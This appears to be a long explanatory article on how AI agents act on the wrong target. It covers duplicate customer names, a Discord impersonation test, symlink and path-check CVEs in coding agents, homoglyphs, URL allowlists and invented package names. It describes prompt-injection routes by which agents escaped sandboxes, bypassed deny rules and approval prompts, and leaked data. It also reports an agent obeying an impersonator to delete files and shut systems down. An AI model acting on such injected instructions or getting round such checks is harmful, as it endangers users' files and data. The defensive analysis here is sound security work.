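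A different lookup avoided both problems. If two customers matched, it required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched too. No agent could then reach the wrong account, provided the customer gave their own address. The earlier models completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer had the name, and Opus 5.5 completed 35 of 40. The lookup works because the address distinguishes the two accounts. In the other tests, agents made several wrong changes after expressing doubt and receiving a reply that fitted either customer. A street address doesn't prove identity, so a real shop would still need customers to log in.

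In practice, few lookup tools seem to return only the first match for a detail that several records can share. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly did this, three of them in test suites. Among tools for real services that limit the number of results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed, but nearly all of them returned at least ten, enough to show two people with the same name.

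An agent can also misidentify the account giving it orders. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on the chat service Discord in which someone changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed the mismatched user ID and refused. In a new private channel, it relied on the name and the tone of the conversation, accepted the person as its owner, and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access.

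Discord had kept the person's user ID the same throughout. The researchers suggest putting the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check against it in every channel. This single case doesn't show how often such deception works, but it does show that an agent can use an identifier correctly in one conversation and ignore it in the next.

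## Why can a file path that looks safe lead somewhere else?

In the experiments on people and accounts, the model picked the wrong target. With file paths, the system can also reach the wrong file after the model has chosen. A coding agent usually has to stay inside one folder, its workspace. Before the agent reads or writes a file, a containment check tests whether the path leads into that folder. Some checks look only at the text of the path, but the file system follows the folders and links on the disk, which can lead somewhere the text doesn't suggest.

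Ordinary file permissions rarely catch the mistake. According to the Linux manual pages, a program's access to a file depends mainly on the user account it runs under. An agent normally runs under its user's account, so it can open any file the user can, unless the containment check or a sandbox stops it. A sandbox limits what a program can access, whoever is running it.

### How a file system follows a path

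Suppose the workspace is "/work/app" and the agent writes the path "/work/app/docs/notes.txt". Linux follows this path from the root directory through "work", "app" and "docs" to "notes.txt". The shorter path "docs/notes.txt" leads to the same file if the program is working in "/work/app", but not if it is working in "/work/app-old".

Two dots in a path mean the parent directory. If the workspace is "/work/app", the path "/work/app/../app-old/notes.txt" starts with the workspace's full name but leads to "/work/app-old/notes.txt", which is outside the workspace.

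A symbolic link can take the search much further away. Developers often use links to share one folder among several projects. If "docs" is a link to "/shared/handbook", then "/work/app/docs/notes.txt" leads to "/shared/handbook/notes.txt", though the original path doesn't show this. An agent that tidies "docs" could change the handbook for every project that uses it, even with no attacker involved.

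A link can also change where a parent step leads. Take the path "/work/app/docs/../notes.txt". If "docs" is an ordinary folder, the two dots go back to "/work/app", and the path leads to "/work/app/notes.txt". If "docs" is the link to the handbook, the system follows it to "/shared/handbook" before it reaches the two dots, so the path leads to "/shared/notes.txt". A program that simplifies the path by deleting "docs/.." gets "/work/app/notes.txt" in both cases, which is wrong when "docs" is a link, so it needs to check the disk to find out which case applies.

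A symbolic link can point to another link, and Linux follows up to 40 of them for a single path before returning an error. When the last component of the path is a link, some operations act on the link itself and others on the file it points to.

Letter case can also affect which file a path leads to. Windows normally treats "FOO.txt" and "foo.txt" as the same file, while Linux treats them as two, according to Microsoft's *Adjust case sensitivity*. But Windows users can make a single directory case-sensitive, so knowing the operating system isn't enough to tell which rule applies. Microsoft says that when a folder held two files whose names differed only in case, the Windows file browser used to show both but open the same one whichever the user selected.

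The table shows how a simple check would handle five paths. It approves any path that begins with "/work/app".

| Path the agent writes | Where it leads | Check approves? | Inside the workspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /work/app/notes.txt | /work/app/notes.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /work/app-old/notes.txt | /work/app-old/notes.txt | Yes | No |
| /work/app/../app-old/notes.txt | /work/app-old/notes.txt | Yes | No |
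| /work/app/docs/notes.txt, where "docs" is a link | /shared/handbook/notes.txt | Yes | No |
| /work/APP/notes.txt, on a system that ignores case | /work/app/notes.txt | No | Yes |

In the last row, the check refuses a file it should have allowed, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. The same mistake is dangerous when a check blocks only forbidden files, because it lets through any path it doesn't recognise.

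Canonicalization prevents most of these problems. The program uses the file system to follow every link and parent step, then checks the resulting full path. Several widely used coding tools skipped this or did it incompletely, and their makers have published the flaws as security advisories. Most have a CVE number, an identifier in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### Treating a shared beginning as a shared folder

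The path "/work/app-old" begins with the characters "/work/app", but the two are separate folders in "/work". A correct check compares whole components, and "app-old" doesn't match "app", so the path is outside "/work/app".

The Filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent use files in directories the user has allowed. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, older versions could give access to unintended files when the beginning of a path matched an allowed directory. Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported the flaw, and the maintainers published it with a fix in July 2025. The server is a reference implementation, meant to show other developers how to build one, so its mistakes may have spread to other servers.

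The records differ slightly on which versions are safe. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), which reproduces GitHub's advisory on the same flaw, lists versions before 0.6.3 as vulnerable, while the CVE record lists those before 0.6.4. Release 2025.7.1 is safe according to both.

A month later Anthropic disclosed the same mistake in Claude Code. *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), from MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". To exploit it, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context. They also needed a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, or a way to create one. Such directories aren't rare, because people often keep an old copy of a project beside the current one, under the same name with a word added. An agent that confused the two copies could have passed the check by accident.

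Canonicalization alone doesn't prevent this error. The canonical form of "/work/app-old" is still "/work/app-old", which still starts with "/work/app". The program has to resolve the path and then compare it one component at a time.

Programmers have made this mistake for decades, partly because some tools are presented in a misleading way. One Python function finds the common beginning of several paths by comparing them character by character. In a harmless example from the documentation of Astral, a company that makes tools for Python programmers, the function compares "/usr/lib" and "/usr/local/lib" and returns "/usr/l", which isn't a directory. A newer function returns "/usr". *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()* (Larson, 2026) explains that the old function has been in Python since at least February 1991 and has caused security problems even in programs written to prevent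 them. Larson blames its placement in Python's module for handling paths, where programmers reasonably expect it to handle them correctly. Python deprecated the function as of version 3.15.

### Checking the name of a link instead of its target

The Filesystem server had a second flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an agent could reach unintended files through symbolic links inside the allowed directories. The text of such a path can be correct, because the link is in an allowed directory and only its target is elsewhere. The maintainers fixed both flaws in the same releases but with separate code changes, since comparing a path's components correctly does not show where a link leads.

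Claude Code had a related problem with deny rules, which list files the agent may not open. A file can have many names, and a deny rule usually includes only one. According to *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, if Claude Code could reach a link to a file the user had denied, it could read the file through the link without triggering the rule. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.7 and disclosed it in February 2026.

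Anthropic had already fixed almost the same flaw in Claude Code. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829* describes versions before 1.0.120 that ignored symbolic links when checking deny rules. The first fix may have missed some cases, or a later change may have brought the problem back. Either is plausible in a tool that opens files in several ways, because each way needs the same check.

Before a program compares a requested path with an access rule, it has to convert both to canonical form. Suppose "/work" is a link to "/disk2/work", and a user denies access to "/work/app/salaries.txt". When the agent asks for that file, the program resolves the path to "/disk2/work/app/salaries.txt". If it compares this with the rule as the user typed it, the two don't match and the agent gets the file.

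The problem extends beyond two development teams. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz reported a symlink flaw that bypassed the user's approval in six major coding assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*). That case also depends on what an approval prompt displays, which the discussion of standard forms covers.

### Treating a different spelling as a different file

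Cursor requires a person's approval before an agent can change certain protected configuration files. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), versions up to 1.6.23 used a case-sensitive check for these files. On a file system that ignores case, a path with different capitals leads to the same file, but the check didn't recognise it as protected.

An attacker could exploit this with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a project's documentation. The agent could then change a protected file, which could let the attacker run code on the user's computer. According to the security firm Lakera, the flaw mattered on Windows and macOS, and some of the protected files control how projects run. Cursor 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalizing paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

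That repair dealt with capital letters, but paths can vary in other ways. A month later, Cursor's makers disclosed that "various NTFS path quirks" could also get around the protection. NTFS is the standard file system on Windows. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, the flaw affected versions up to 1.7.44, so the case fix in 1.7 hadn't covered it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.0.

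A developer who tries to imitate a file system's rules for matching names has to know all of them, and ignoring case everywhere isn't safe. On a typical Linux machine, "/work/app" and "/work/APP" are separate folders. If the user allowed only the first, a containment check that ignored case would also approve files in the second. A deny rule that ignored case would do little harm there, since at worst it would block extra files.

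It is more reliable to use the file system to find which file the path leads to. This also accounts for quirks the developer doesn't know about, as long as the same file system will carry out the operation.

### What to do when a path can't be resolved

By 2026 Cursor resolved paths before writing to them and checked that the result was inside the workspace. But if resolution failed, Cursor wrote to the original, unresolved path without asking for approval, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549*. A malicious agent could make resolution fail and write outside the workspace through a link. The possible effects included running code outside the sandbox, and the user only had to make an innocent request. Cursor 3.0 fixed the flaw, which became public in June 2026.

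The fallback may have been there to let agents create new files, which they do all the time. A file that doesn't exist yet can't be resolved in the usual way, so if the program refused every path that failed to resolve, the agent could never create one.

A file can be missing in two ways. Suppose an agent wants to write "/work/app/draft.txt". If the folder has no entry called "draft.txt", the new file will go into the workspace. If the entry exists but is a link to something that doesn't, the system may create the file at the other end of the link. An ordinary lookup reports the same error in both cases, but a program on Linux can tell them apart by examining the entry itself without following the link.

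A program can refuse paths it can't resolve and still let agents create files. It resolves the parent folder, which must already exist, and checks that this folder is in the workspace. Then it looks up the last name in the path. If nothing has that name, the agent may create the file. If the name belongs to a link that the program can't resolve, or the lookup fails for another reason, such as lack of permission to search a folder, the program refuses. This will sometimes block a legitimate write, but a user can deal with an error message much more easily than with a file changed somewhere else on the computer.

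Cursor's makers disclosed another flaw on the same day. Cursor's sandbox allowed a command to write in its working directory, but the agent could change which directory that was. According to *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, a malicious agent could therefore make places outside the workspace writable. A perfect path check wouldn't have helped, because the files were inside the directory that the sandbox permitted. The user, or a program that the agent can't influence, has to set the workspace.

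### Two programs that are safe only separately

Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandboxed process and wrote files for the agent from another process outside the sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861*, the two processes together could write outside the workspace, though neither could by itself.

The sandboxed process could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The sandbox allowed this because creating the link didn't change anything outside the workspace. When Claude Code later wrote to a path that went through the link, the unsandboxed process followed the link and wrote to the outside location without asking the user. That process had the user's full permissions, and the path it received appeared to be in the workspace.

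To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context so that the agent would run a suitable command in the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and most users received the update automatically.

A developer testing either process alone could have concluded that it was properly confined. The sandbox limited where a command could write but not where its links could point, and the file writer relied on a path that the sandboxed process could redirect. The protection would have held if both had used the same resolved target. One way to do this is to put the file writer under the same limits as the shell, so that the operating system blocks any write that ends up outside the allowed area. Another is for the file writer to resolve the path itself and refuse any target outside that area, even if an earlier check approved the path. Someone could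 still swap the link between the check and the write, so this second method also needs protection against changes in that interval or a safer way of opening files.

Forbidding links altogether would be simpler. It would also break projects that use them for ordinary purposes, like the shared handbook.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-88968, appeared in November 2026 and affected macOS. A developer writing as rulestack (2026) describes it in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect...*. Claude Code's file tools still ran outside the sandbox that held its shell commands, and code in the sandbox could redirect an edit. The April fix seems to have closed one route but left the two processes separate.

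### How much the advisories prove

An advisory confirmed by the maker is strong evidence that a flaw existed and that a particular version fixed it. Reading the advisories in order of publication also shows how often the same products needed another fix.

| Published | Flaw | Product | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | Shared beginning (CVE-2025-53110) | MCP Filesystem server | 2025.7.1 |
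| 2 July 2025 | Link not resolved (CVE-2025-53109) | MCP Filesystem server | 2025.7.1 |
| August 2025 | Shared beginning (CVE-2025-54794) | Claude Code | 0.2.111 |
| 3 October 2025 | Letter case (CVE-2025-59944) | Cursor | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | Deny rule and link (CVE-2025-59829) | Claude Code | 1.0.120 |
| 4 November 2025 | NTFS spellings (CVE-2025-64108) | Cursor | 2.0 |
| 6 February 2026 | Deny rule and link (CVE-2026-25724) | Claude Code | 2.1.7 |
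| 21 April 2026 | Two processes (CVE-2026-39861) | Claude Code | 2.1.64 |
| 25 June 2026 | Failed resolution (CVE-2026-50549) | Cursor | 3.0 |
| 25 June 2026 | Working directory (CVE-2026-50548) | Cursor | 3.0 |

Readers can't use the list to rank the products. Claude Code and Cursor are popular, so researchers have more reason to examine them, and their makers publish what the researchers find. A tool may have no advisories because it is well built or because nobody has examined it.

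Severity scores rate how bad an attack could be on a scale from 0 to 10. GitHub gave the February deny-rule flaw 2.3 because an attacker gained only limited access, and the failed-resolution flaw 9.3 because it could let an agent take over the computer. For the flaw involving two processes, GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists two different scores, 7.7 from GitHub and 10.0 from NVD. They used different versions of the scoring system, and GitHub also assumed that an attack needed certain conditions and some involvement by the user, while NVD assumed neither.

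None of this shows how often anyone exploited the flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its own assessment to many CVE records, and it marked exploitation as "none" for five of the ten flaws in the table, including the letter-case flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025). This rating means CISA knew of no attacks and no public demonstration. But it made these assessments very early. Timestamps in MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) show that CISA assessed that flaw about 15 minutes after publication. It assessed the deny-rule flaw after an hour and a half, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026). A link to an article about that flaw's discovery was added to the record in late March, but CISA's entry still dates from the first day.

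In June 2026, a statistical model used across the security industry estimated a chance of about 0.17% that someone would exploit the two-process flaw in the following 30 days. The model relies on public information about a flaw and about past attacks, so it could easily miss a rare, targeted attack. Victims might also miss such an attack, because in most logs a file that an agent opens through a link looks like a file that the user opened.

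## Can an agent tell apart two names that look the same?

The path flaws arose because one file can have several names that look different. Two names can also look identical but refer to different targets. An agent that reads them as text can often tell them apart, but models sometimes misread an unusual character or replace it with an ordinary one, which changes the name.

### Shapes, codes and tokens

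People recognise letters by their shapes, but a computer stores each character as a number, called its code point, and a font supplies the shape. Homoglyphs are characters with different code points that look the same or nearly the same. A program can distinguish homoglyphs, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", by their code points, but the code points alone don't show that a person would confuse them.

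Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, compares word counts for a short sentence that contains emojis and the word "love" in decorative letters. A person counts eight words, but one text-analysis program counted nine and two others counted thirteen.

A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Software called a tokenizer builds the tokens from character codes. Replacing a letter in a familiar word with a similar-looking letter from another alphabet usually changes the tokens, so the model has some evidence that the word is different. But it can connect the new letter with the one it replaced only if it learned the resemblance in training. It may not recognise the letter, or it may recognise it so easily that it treats the altered name as the familiar one.

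Some agents work from screenshots, so they receive pixels instead of text and are in much the same position as a person. If the font draws two letters identically, the screenshot doesn't show the difference, and even a better model couldn't tell them apart from the image alone.

### Two ways to store "café" and two kinds of "a"

A computer can store "café" as four code points or five, because "é" can be either a single character or an ordinary "e" followed by a separate accent. Both versions look the same, but a program that compares the code points finds them unequal.

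Unicode, the standard that assigns the code points, has a remedy called normalization, in which a program converts both words to the same form, either by joining each letter to its accent or by splitting them, so that they match. Every part of a system has to do this consistently. According to UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview*, if a login system normalizes usernames at registration but not at sign-in, an attacker could register a name that looks identical to someone else's.

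Normalization doesn't help with the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which stay different under all four Unicode normalization forms. This is deliberate, because normalization merges different ways of writing the same character, and these are separate letters from separate alphabets that look the same.

A program needs a table of confusable characters to detect that an ordinary "café" looks the same as one that contains a Cyrillic "а". The Unicode Consortium publishes such a table in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39.

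1. It splits accented letters, so that both words have five code points.
2. It removes invisible characters, if there are any.
3. It replaces each character with its prototype, which stands for all the characters of that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a".
4. It splits accented letters again, in case the third step introduced any.

The standard calls the result a skeleton. The two words now have the same skeleton, so the program reports them as confusable. For text that includes a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, it first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

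| Pair of names | Equal after normalization? | Same skeleton? |
|---|---|---|
| "café" with four code points and with five | Yes | Yes |
| Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" | No | Yes |
| "plan1" with a digit and "planl" with a letter | No | Yes |
| "example" and "exampel" | No | No |

### Why the table can't decide identity

A shared skeleton means only that someone might mistake one name for the other. In the third row, "plan1" and "planl" share a skeleton because the table gives the digit 1 and the lowercase "l" the same prototype, but they could be two real files. If a program treated files with the same skeleton as one file, an edit to "plan1" could end up in "planl".

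Removing invisible characters can also turn two words with different meanings into the same string. In a Persian example from the standard, a word means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it.

The table also links characters in chains, for example connecting a Coptic letter to the Latin "c" through a Greek letter that resembles both. The Unicode Consortium accepts that this makes the test too broad in some cases, because measuring how close two shapes are would take much more computation and better data. The Consortium also revises the table, so a name's skeleton can change from one version to the next. If a service used skeletons as account identifiers, an update could give two customers the same identifier.

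A developer writing as paultendo counted 31 characters for which the confusables.txt table and NFKC, one of the four normalization forms, give different results (*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*).

A missing match doesn't prove that a name is safe either. The table covers visual resemblance, so it doesn't flag misspellings such as "exampel", and it also misses many lookalike characters. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) found that the version at the time covered only 980 of the 123,006 characters allowed in domain names. An automatic comparison of character images raised the number with a known lookalike to 13,210. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020) predicted another 8,452 unrecorded lookalikes. After inspecting a random sample, the researchers concluded only that some were probably real.

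So the table works best as a source of warnings. If an agent is about to email a new address with the same skeleton as an existing contact but different code points, the program can stop and ask the user. The mail server determines which mailbox the address leads to. An agent can't even be sure whether "mark" and "Mark" lead to the same mailbox because, as the Unicode Consortium points out, there is no way to ask a mail server which spellings it treats as the same.

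### How domain names limit lookalikes

At the protocol level, domain names contain only English letters, digits and hyphens. A name with other characters, called an internationalized domain name, therefore has a second form, written in the permitted characters using an encoding called Punycode and marked by the prefix "xn--". Suzuki and colleagues give the example of "阿里巴巴.com", Alibaba's Chinese name, which becomes "xn--tsta8290bfzd.com". Two different domain names can look identical in a browser, but their encoded forms differ, and they can have different owners.

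In 2002, two researchers registered a lookalike domain containing two Russian letters, according to Suzuki and colleagues. The problem stayed mostly theoretical for years because few people used internationalized domain names and few browsers could display them. By the end of 2017 there were an estimated 7.5 million of these names, up from 2.0 million in 2009. In 2018 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that someone had imitated its address with a lookalike domain.

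Registries can limit which names people register. Each top-level domain, such as .com or .jp, has a list of permitted characters. Japan's registry allows English letters, digits, hyphens and Japanese writing, so nobody can register an accented imitation of an English name there. The list for .com includes many more lookalikes. A registry can also treat two characters as variants of each other, so that registering one name blocks any other that differs only by the variant.

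Browsers guard against some lookalike names by displaying them in encoded form. After a widely read blog post in April 2017, Firefox and Chrome began doing this for names that mix certain scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. Suzuki and colleagues found that in 2019 browsers still displayed mixtures of Latin and Chinese characters normally and couldn't identify lookalikes between Chinese characters and Japanese katakana. A test for mixed scripts also misses names written entirely in Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. Blocking every such name would be unfair to people who write in Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Cyrillic lookalike of "circle", which would be appropriate under Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain but suspicious under .com.

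These display rules help an agent only if it looks at the browser's address bar. An agent that fetches pages through a tool usually works with the address as it appeared in a message or on a page. A developer could convert every domain to its encoded form first, and the "xn--" would then be visible even to a model that didn't recognise the odd letter. But genuine Chinese and Russian addresses would have the same prefix, so the prefix alone can't show that something is wrong.

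### What tests of models have found

The most direct evidence on homoglyphs, or lookalike characters, comes from *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), which looked for a way to stop students from pasting assignments into chatbots. Replacing characters with homoglyphs didn't work well on its own. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a textbook problem even after the researchers had altered nearly every character, probably because the models had seen the original in training.

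The researchers then reworded problems where necessary and inserted lookalike digits that the models had failed to identify. They eventually got wrong answers to all 69 questions in the main experiment, changing an average of about three characters in each. For both chatbots, at least one question had no changed characters, so the rewording alone presumably caused some of the errors.

The models often solved the familiar version of a problem instead of the altered one. One well-known puzzle involves an 8-gallon jug. When the researchers replaced the 8 with a character that looks like 6, Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In another problem, ChatGPT ignored a lookalike 7 in "7x" and gave a proof about "x". ChatGPT also once said that some symbols seemed not to have displayed correctly, then solved the familiar problem.

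These results don't show how often models recognise homoglyphs, because the researchers chose characters that the models had already missed. The experiment also didn't test tool calls, whose outcome depends on whether the model copies a name or rewrites it. Suppose a stranger asks for the launch notes from an address that looks like a colleague's. If the model copies that address into its email tool, the notes go to the stranger. If it happens to retype the address in ordinary letters, they go to the colleague. If the tool replies to a message by its ID, the notes go to the stranger however the model reads the address.

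Few tests seem to give agents lookalike names and record which target they act on. A closely related paper, *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), describes 11 kinds of deceptive link that could mislead a group of cooperating agents. Some imitate well-known domains by adding or replacing one letter. Others put a familiar name in a part of the link that the attacker controls, so the model has to pick out the part of the address that identifies the site.

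In a larger experiment, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (*ClaimMirage*, 2026) asked five open-weight models, without tools, whether misspelled versions of 64 brands' domains deserved a security alert. Some of the names also contained a claim of legitimacy, such as "not-phishing" or "official". In one setup, where the prompt supplied the brand's real domain, denials like "not-phishing" cut Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate by 45.3 percentage points compared with neutral wording of the same length, but had no effect on Gemma 3 27B. Words like "official" raised Llama's alert rate by 65.6 points when the prompt named no brand.

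None of the five models is among today's strongest, and the misspellings used ordinary letters, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a current agent would handle homoglyphs. But the experiment shows a risk in asking a model whether a name looks trustworthy, because whoever registered the name chose any reassuring words in it. If the real domain is known, a program can compare the two strings exactly, and adding such words to a fake domain won't make it match. The model is then needed only to judge whether a different domain has a legitimate purpose.

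### When the model replaces an unusual character

Agents can also mishandle a name whose unusual character was not meant to deceive. Many word processors turn a straight apostrophe (') into a curly one (’), and people paste the result into folder names. In *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures*, a user describes a project on a Mac whose folder name contained a curly apostrophe. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, created a second folder with a straight apostrophe and wrote its edits there. The editing tools reported success, but the reading tool still opened the old files.

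Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained that the model changes the apostrophe when it writes the tool call. The file system treats the two apostrophes as different characters, so the changed path names a different folder. In another thread, *Agent terminal commands fail when workspace path contains apostrophe*, the staff said this also happened on Windows. They later found that version 3.23.13 still had the problem and said nobody was actively working on it. They suggested renaming the folder or opening it through a link with no apostrophe in its name. However, a link gives the folder an alias, which some containment checks have handled badly.

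Similar complaints go back at least to January 2025. In *Inability to work with files with smart/curly quotes/apostrophes*, users reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise curly quotes but wrote straight ones instead, even when asked for curly ones. This sometimes broke programs, because a straight apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text in code. Another user reported in *Unicode apostrophes get replaced with ASCII apostophes in all edits* that they had to reject hundreds of unrelated changes one by one. These are individual reports about a few models, and they don't show how common the problem is in the newest ones.

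Unusual spaces are harder to notice. macOS puts a narrow no-break space before "AM" or "PM" in the names of screenshots, according to *Changeset 60411* (audrasjb, 2025), the record of a fix to the website software WordPress. This space looks much like an ordinary one but has a different code point. In *Unable to attach screenshot images in macOS 14.0 when Wikilinks turned off*, users of the note-taking app Obsidian traced a failure to this character and reported that the same steps had worked on macOS 13. A WordPress bug report describes a similar failure, in which the software replaced the space with a question mark when someone uploaded a screenshot.

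The same character caused a failure in Pi, a coding agent whose file-reading tool couldn't open these screenshots, probably because the user or the model had written an ordinary space in the file name. Pi's developers fixed this in version 0.21.0 by making the tool try the Mac spelling as well. Docs.rs' *oxi-agent 0.8.0*, a software library for building agents, includes a similar fallback.

WordPress converts every unusual space in a file's name to an ordinary one when it stores an upload. It can do this because it chooses the stored name, but an agent usually has to find a file by the name the file already has.

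Trying a second spelling of a file name is a sensible way to read a screenshot, but it's riskier before deleting or overwriting a file, because a folder can contain two files whose names differ only in the type of space character. In those cases, the program should first check how many files match and ask the user if there's more than one. Writing needs care even when there's no second file with a similar name, because a slightly wrong name or path may create a new file.

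## Does a web address or package name lead where the agent expects?

A web address or package name leads to something that other people run and can change without telling anyone, whereas a file path usually leads to something on a computer that the user controls. An agent can copy an address or package name perfectly and still reach the wrong site or install a stranger's code.

### From an address to a page

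Suppose the launch notes are at "https://docs.example.com/launch/notes?version=2". The scheme, "https", determines how to connect. The host, "docs.example.com", names the server to contact. The path, "/launch/notes", identifies a page on that server, and the query, "version=2", gives the server extra details. An agent's fetching tool opens the address in four steps.

1. It parses the address, which means splitting it into these parts.
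2. It looks up the host in the domain name system and gets a numerical network address.
3. It connects to the server at that network address and sends the path and query.
4. The server returns either the page or a redirect, which is a reply containing another web address. After a redirect, the tool starts again at the first step with the new address.

A developer may add a check so that the agent opens only approved sites. If the check and the fetching tool parse addresses with different software, they may find different hosts in the same address. Under the internet standard RFC 3986, the part containing the host ends at the next slash, question mark or hash sign. The standard doesn't allow backslashes in an address, but a lenient program may read past one. Browsers follow the WHATWG URL Standard, which treats a backslash in a web address as a slash, so the host ends there. An attacker could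 use this difference to get the check to approve one host and the tool to contact another. To prevent this, the developer can parse the address once and have both the check and the tool use the result.

Redirects cause trouble even when the programs agree. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites them as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A link can start on a trusted domain and immediately forward the agent to another, which a check of the first address doesn't cover.

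The defence against unwanted redirects is to check each new address before following it. This keeps the agent away from unapproved sites, but the first server has already received whatever was in the original address's path and query. A page can also redirect a browser with a script after it loads, so an agent that uses a browser needs to check those addresses too. Strict rules can also block ordinary sign-in pages and shortened links, which rely on redirects.

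### Which part of the host to trust

People read a domain name from the left, but the registered part is at the right-hand end. Chiba and colleagues explain that whoever registers "example.com" can create "help.example.com" or any other subdomain. The subdomain can include another organisation's full domain name, so the beginning of a hostname doesn't show who controls it.

Claude Code's web-fetching tool could open pages on certain trusted domains, such as the site for Python's documentation, without asking the user. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), the tool checked only whether the host started with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a domain that passed. The agent might then have contacted the attacker's server without the user's consent and leaked data. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) dates the advisory to 3 February 2026. Anthropic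 had disclosed the same kind of mistake in Claude Code's folder check six months earlier.

A correct check compares the whole host with the trusted one. To allow subdomains too, it also accepts hosts that end with a dot followed by the trusted domain.

Even an exact hostname match approves too much when many people publish on one host. Claude Code's approved sites also included huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), approving the host approved every path on it, including repositories that an attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who got instructions into the agent's context could use the agent's requests as a hidden signal.

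*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security firm Netcraft, describes a similar problem with Perplexity, an AI search engine. When a user asked for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a fake page on Google Sites, a free website builder. Google owned the host, but a stranger had made the page. On shared hosts like this one, a check has to cover both the host and the part of the path that identifies the publisher.

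### Package names that models make up

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a registry is a public service that stores packages under unique names. Python programmers mostly use the PyPI registry, and JavaScript programmers use npm. An installation command often needs only the package's name, and installing a package can run its code straight away.

Models sometimes write a plausible package name that nobody has registered. This does little harm at first, because the installer just returns an error. But anyone can upload a package to either registry, and if an attacker registers the name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

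Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow, along with tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then checked every name against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

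The models generated 2.23 million package names, 19.7% of which were for packages that didn't exist. OpenAI's models, the only commercial ones tested, invented 5.2% of their package names, and the open models invented 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

An attacker benefits most from a name that the model will produce again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

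Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of the packages it named, 3.6%, and GPT-5.4-mini the largest, 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was in between. So leading open models had caught up with commercial ones, which were hardly better than the best of 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names only from code and installation commands and didn't ask the models for lists. He also didn't test agents that can look packages up, which might make far fewer mistakes.

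Invented package names are easy to overcount because Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, code that uses scikit-image imports it as "skimage". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted correct code like this as an error. When he removed such cases and checked names against the live registries, every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth.

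All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach customers of several AI companies by registering just one of them. In November 2026, Churilov checked 2,282 invented names and found that people had registered 25 of them (1.1%) as real packages in about six months. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The list of shared names had been public by mistake during this time. People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the study could have detected only a large increase.

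The models still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Smaller models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Supplying relevant information through a retrieval system cut the rate to 11.5%.

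### Checking a package before and after installation

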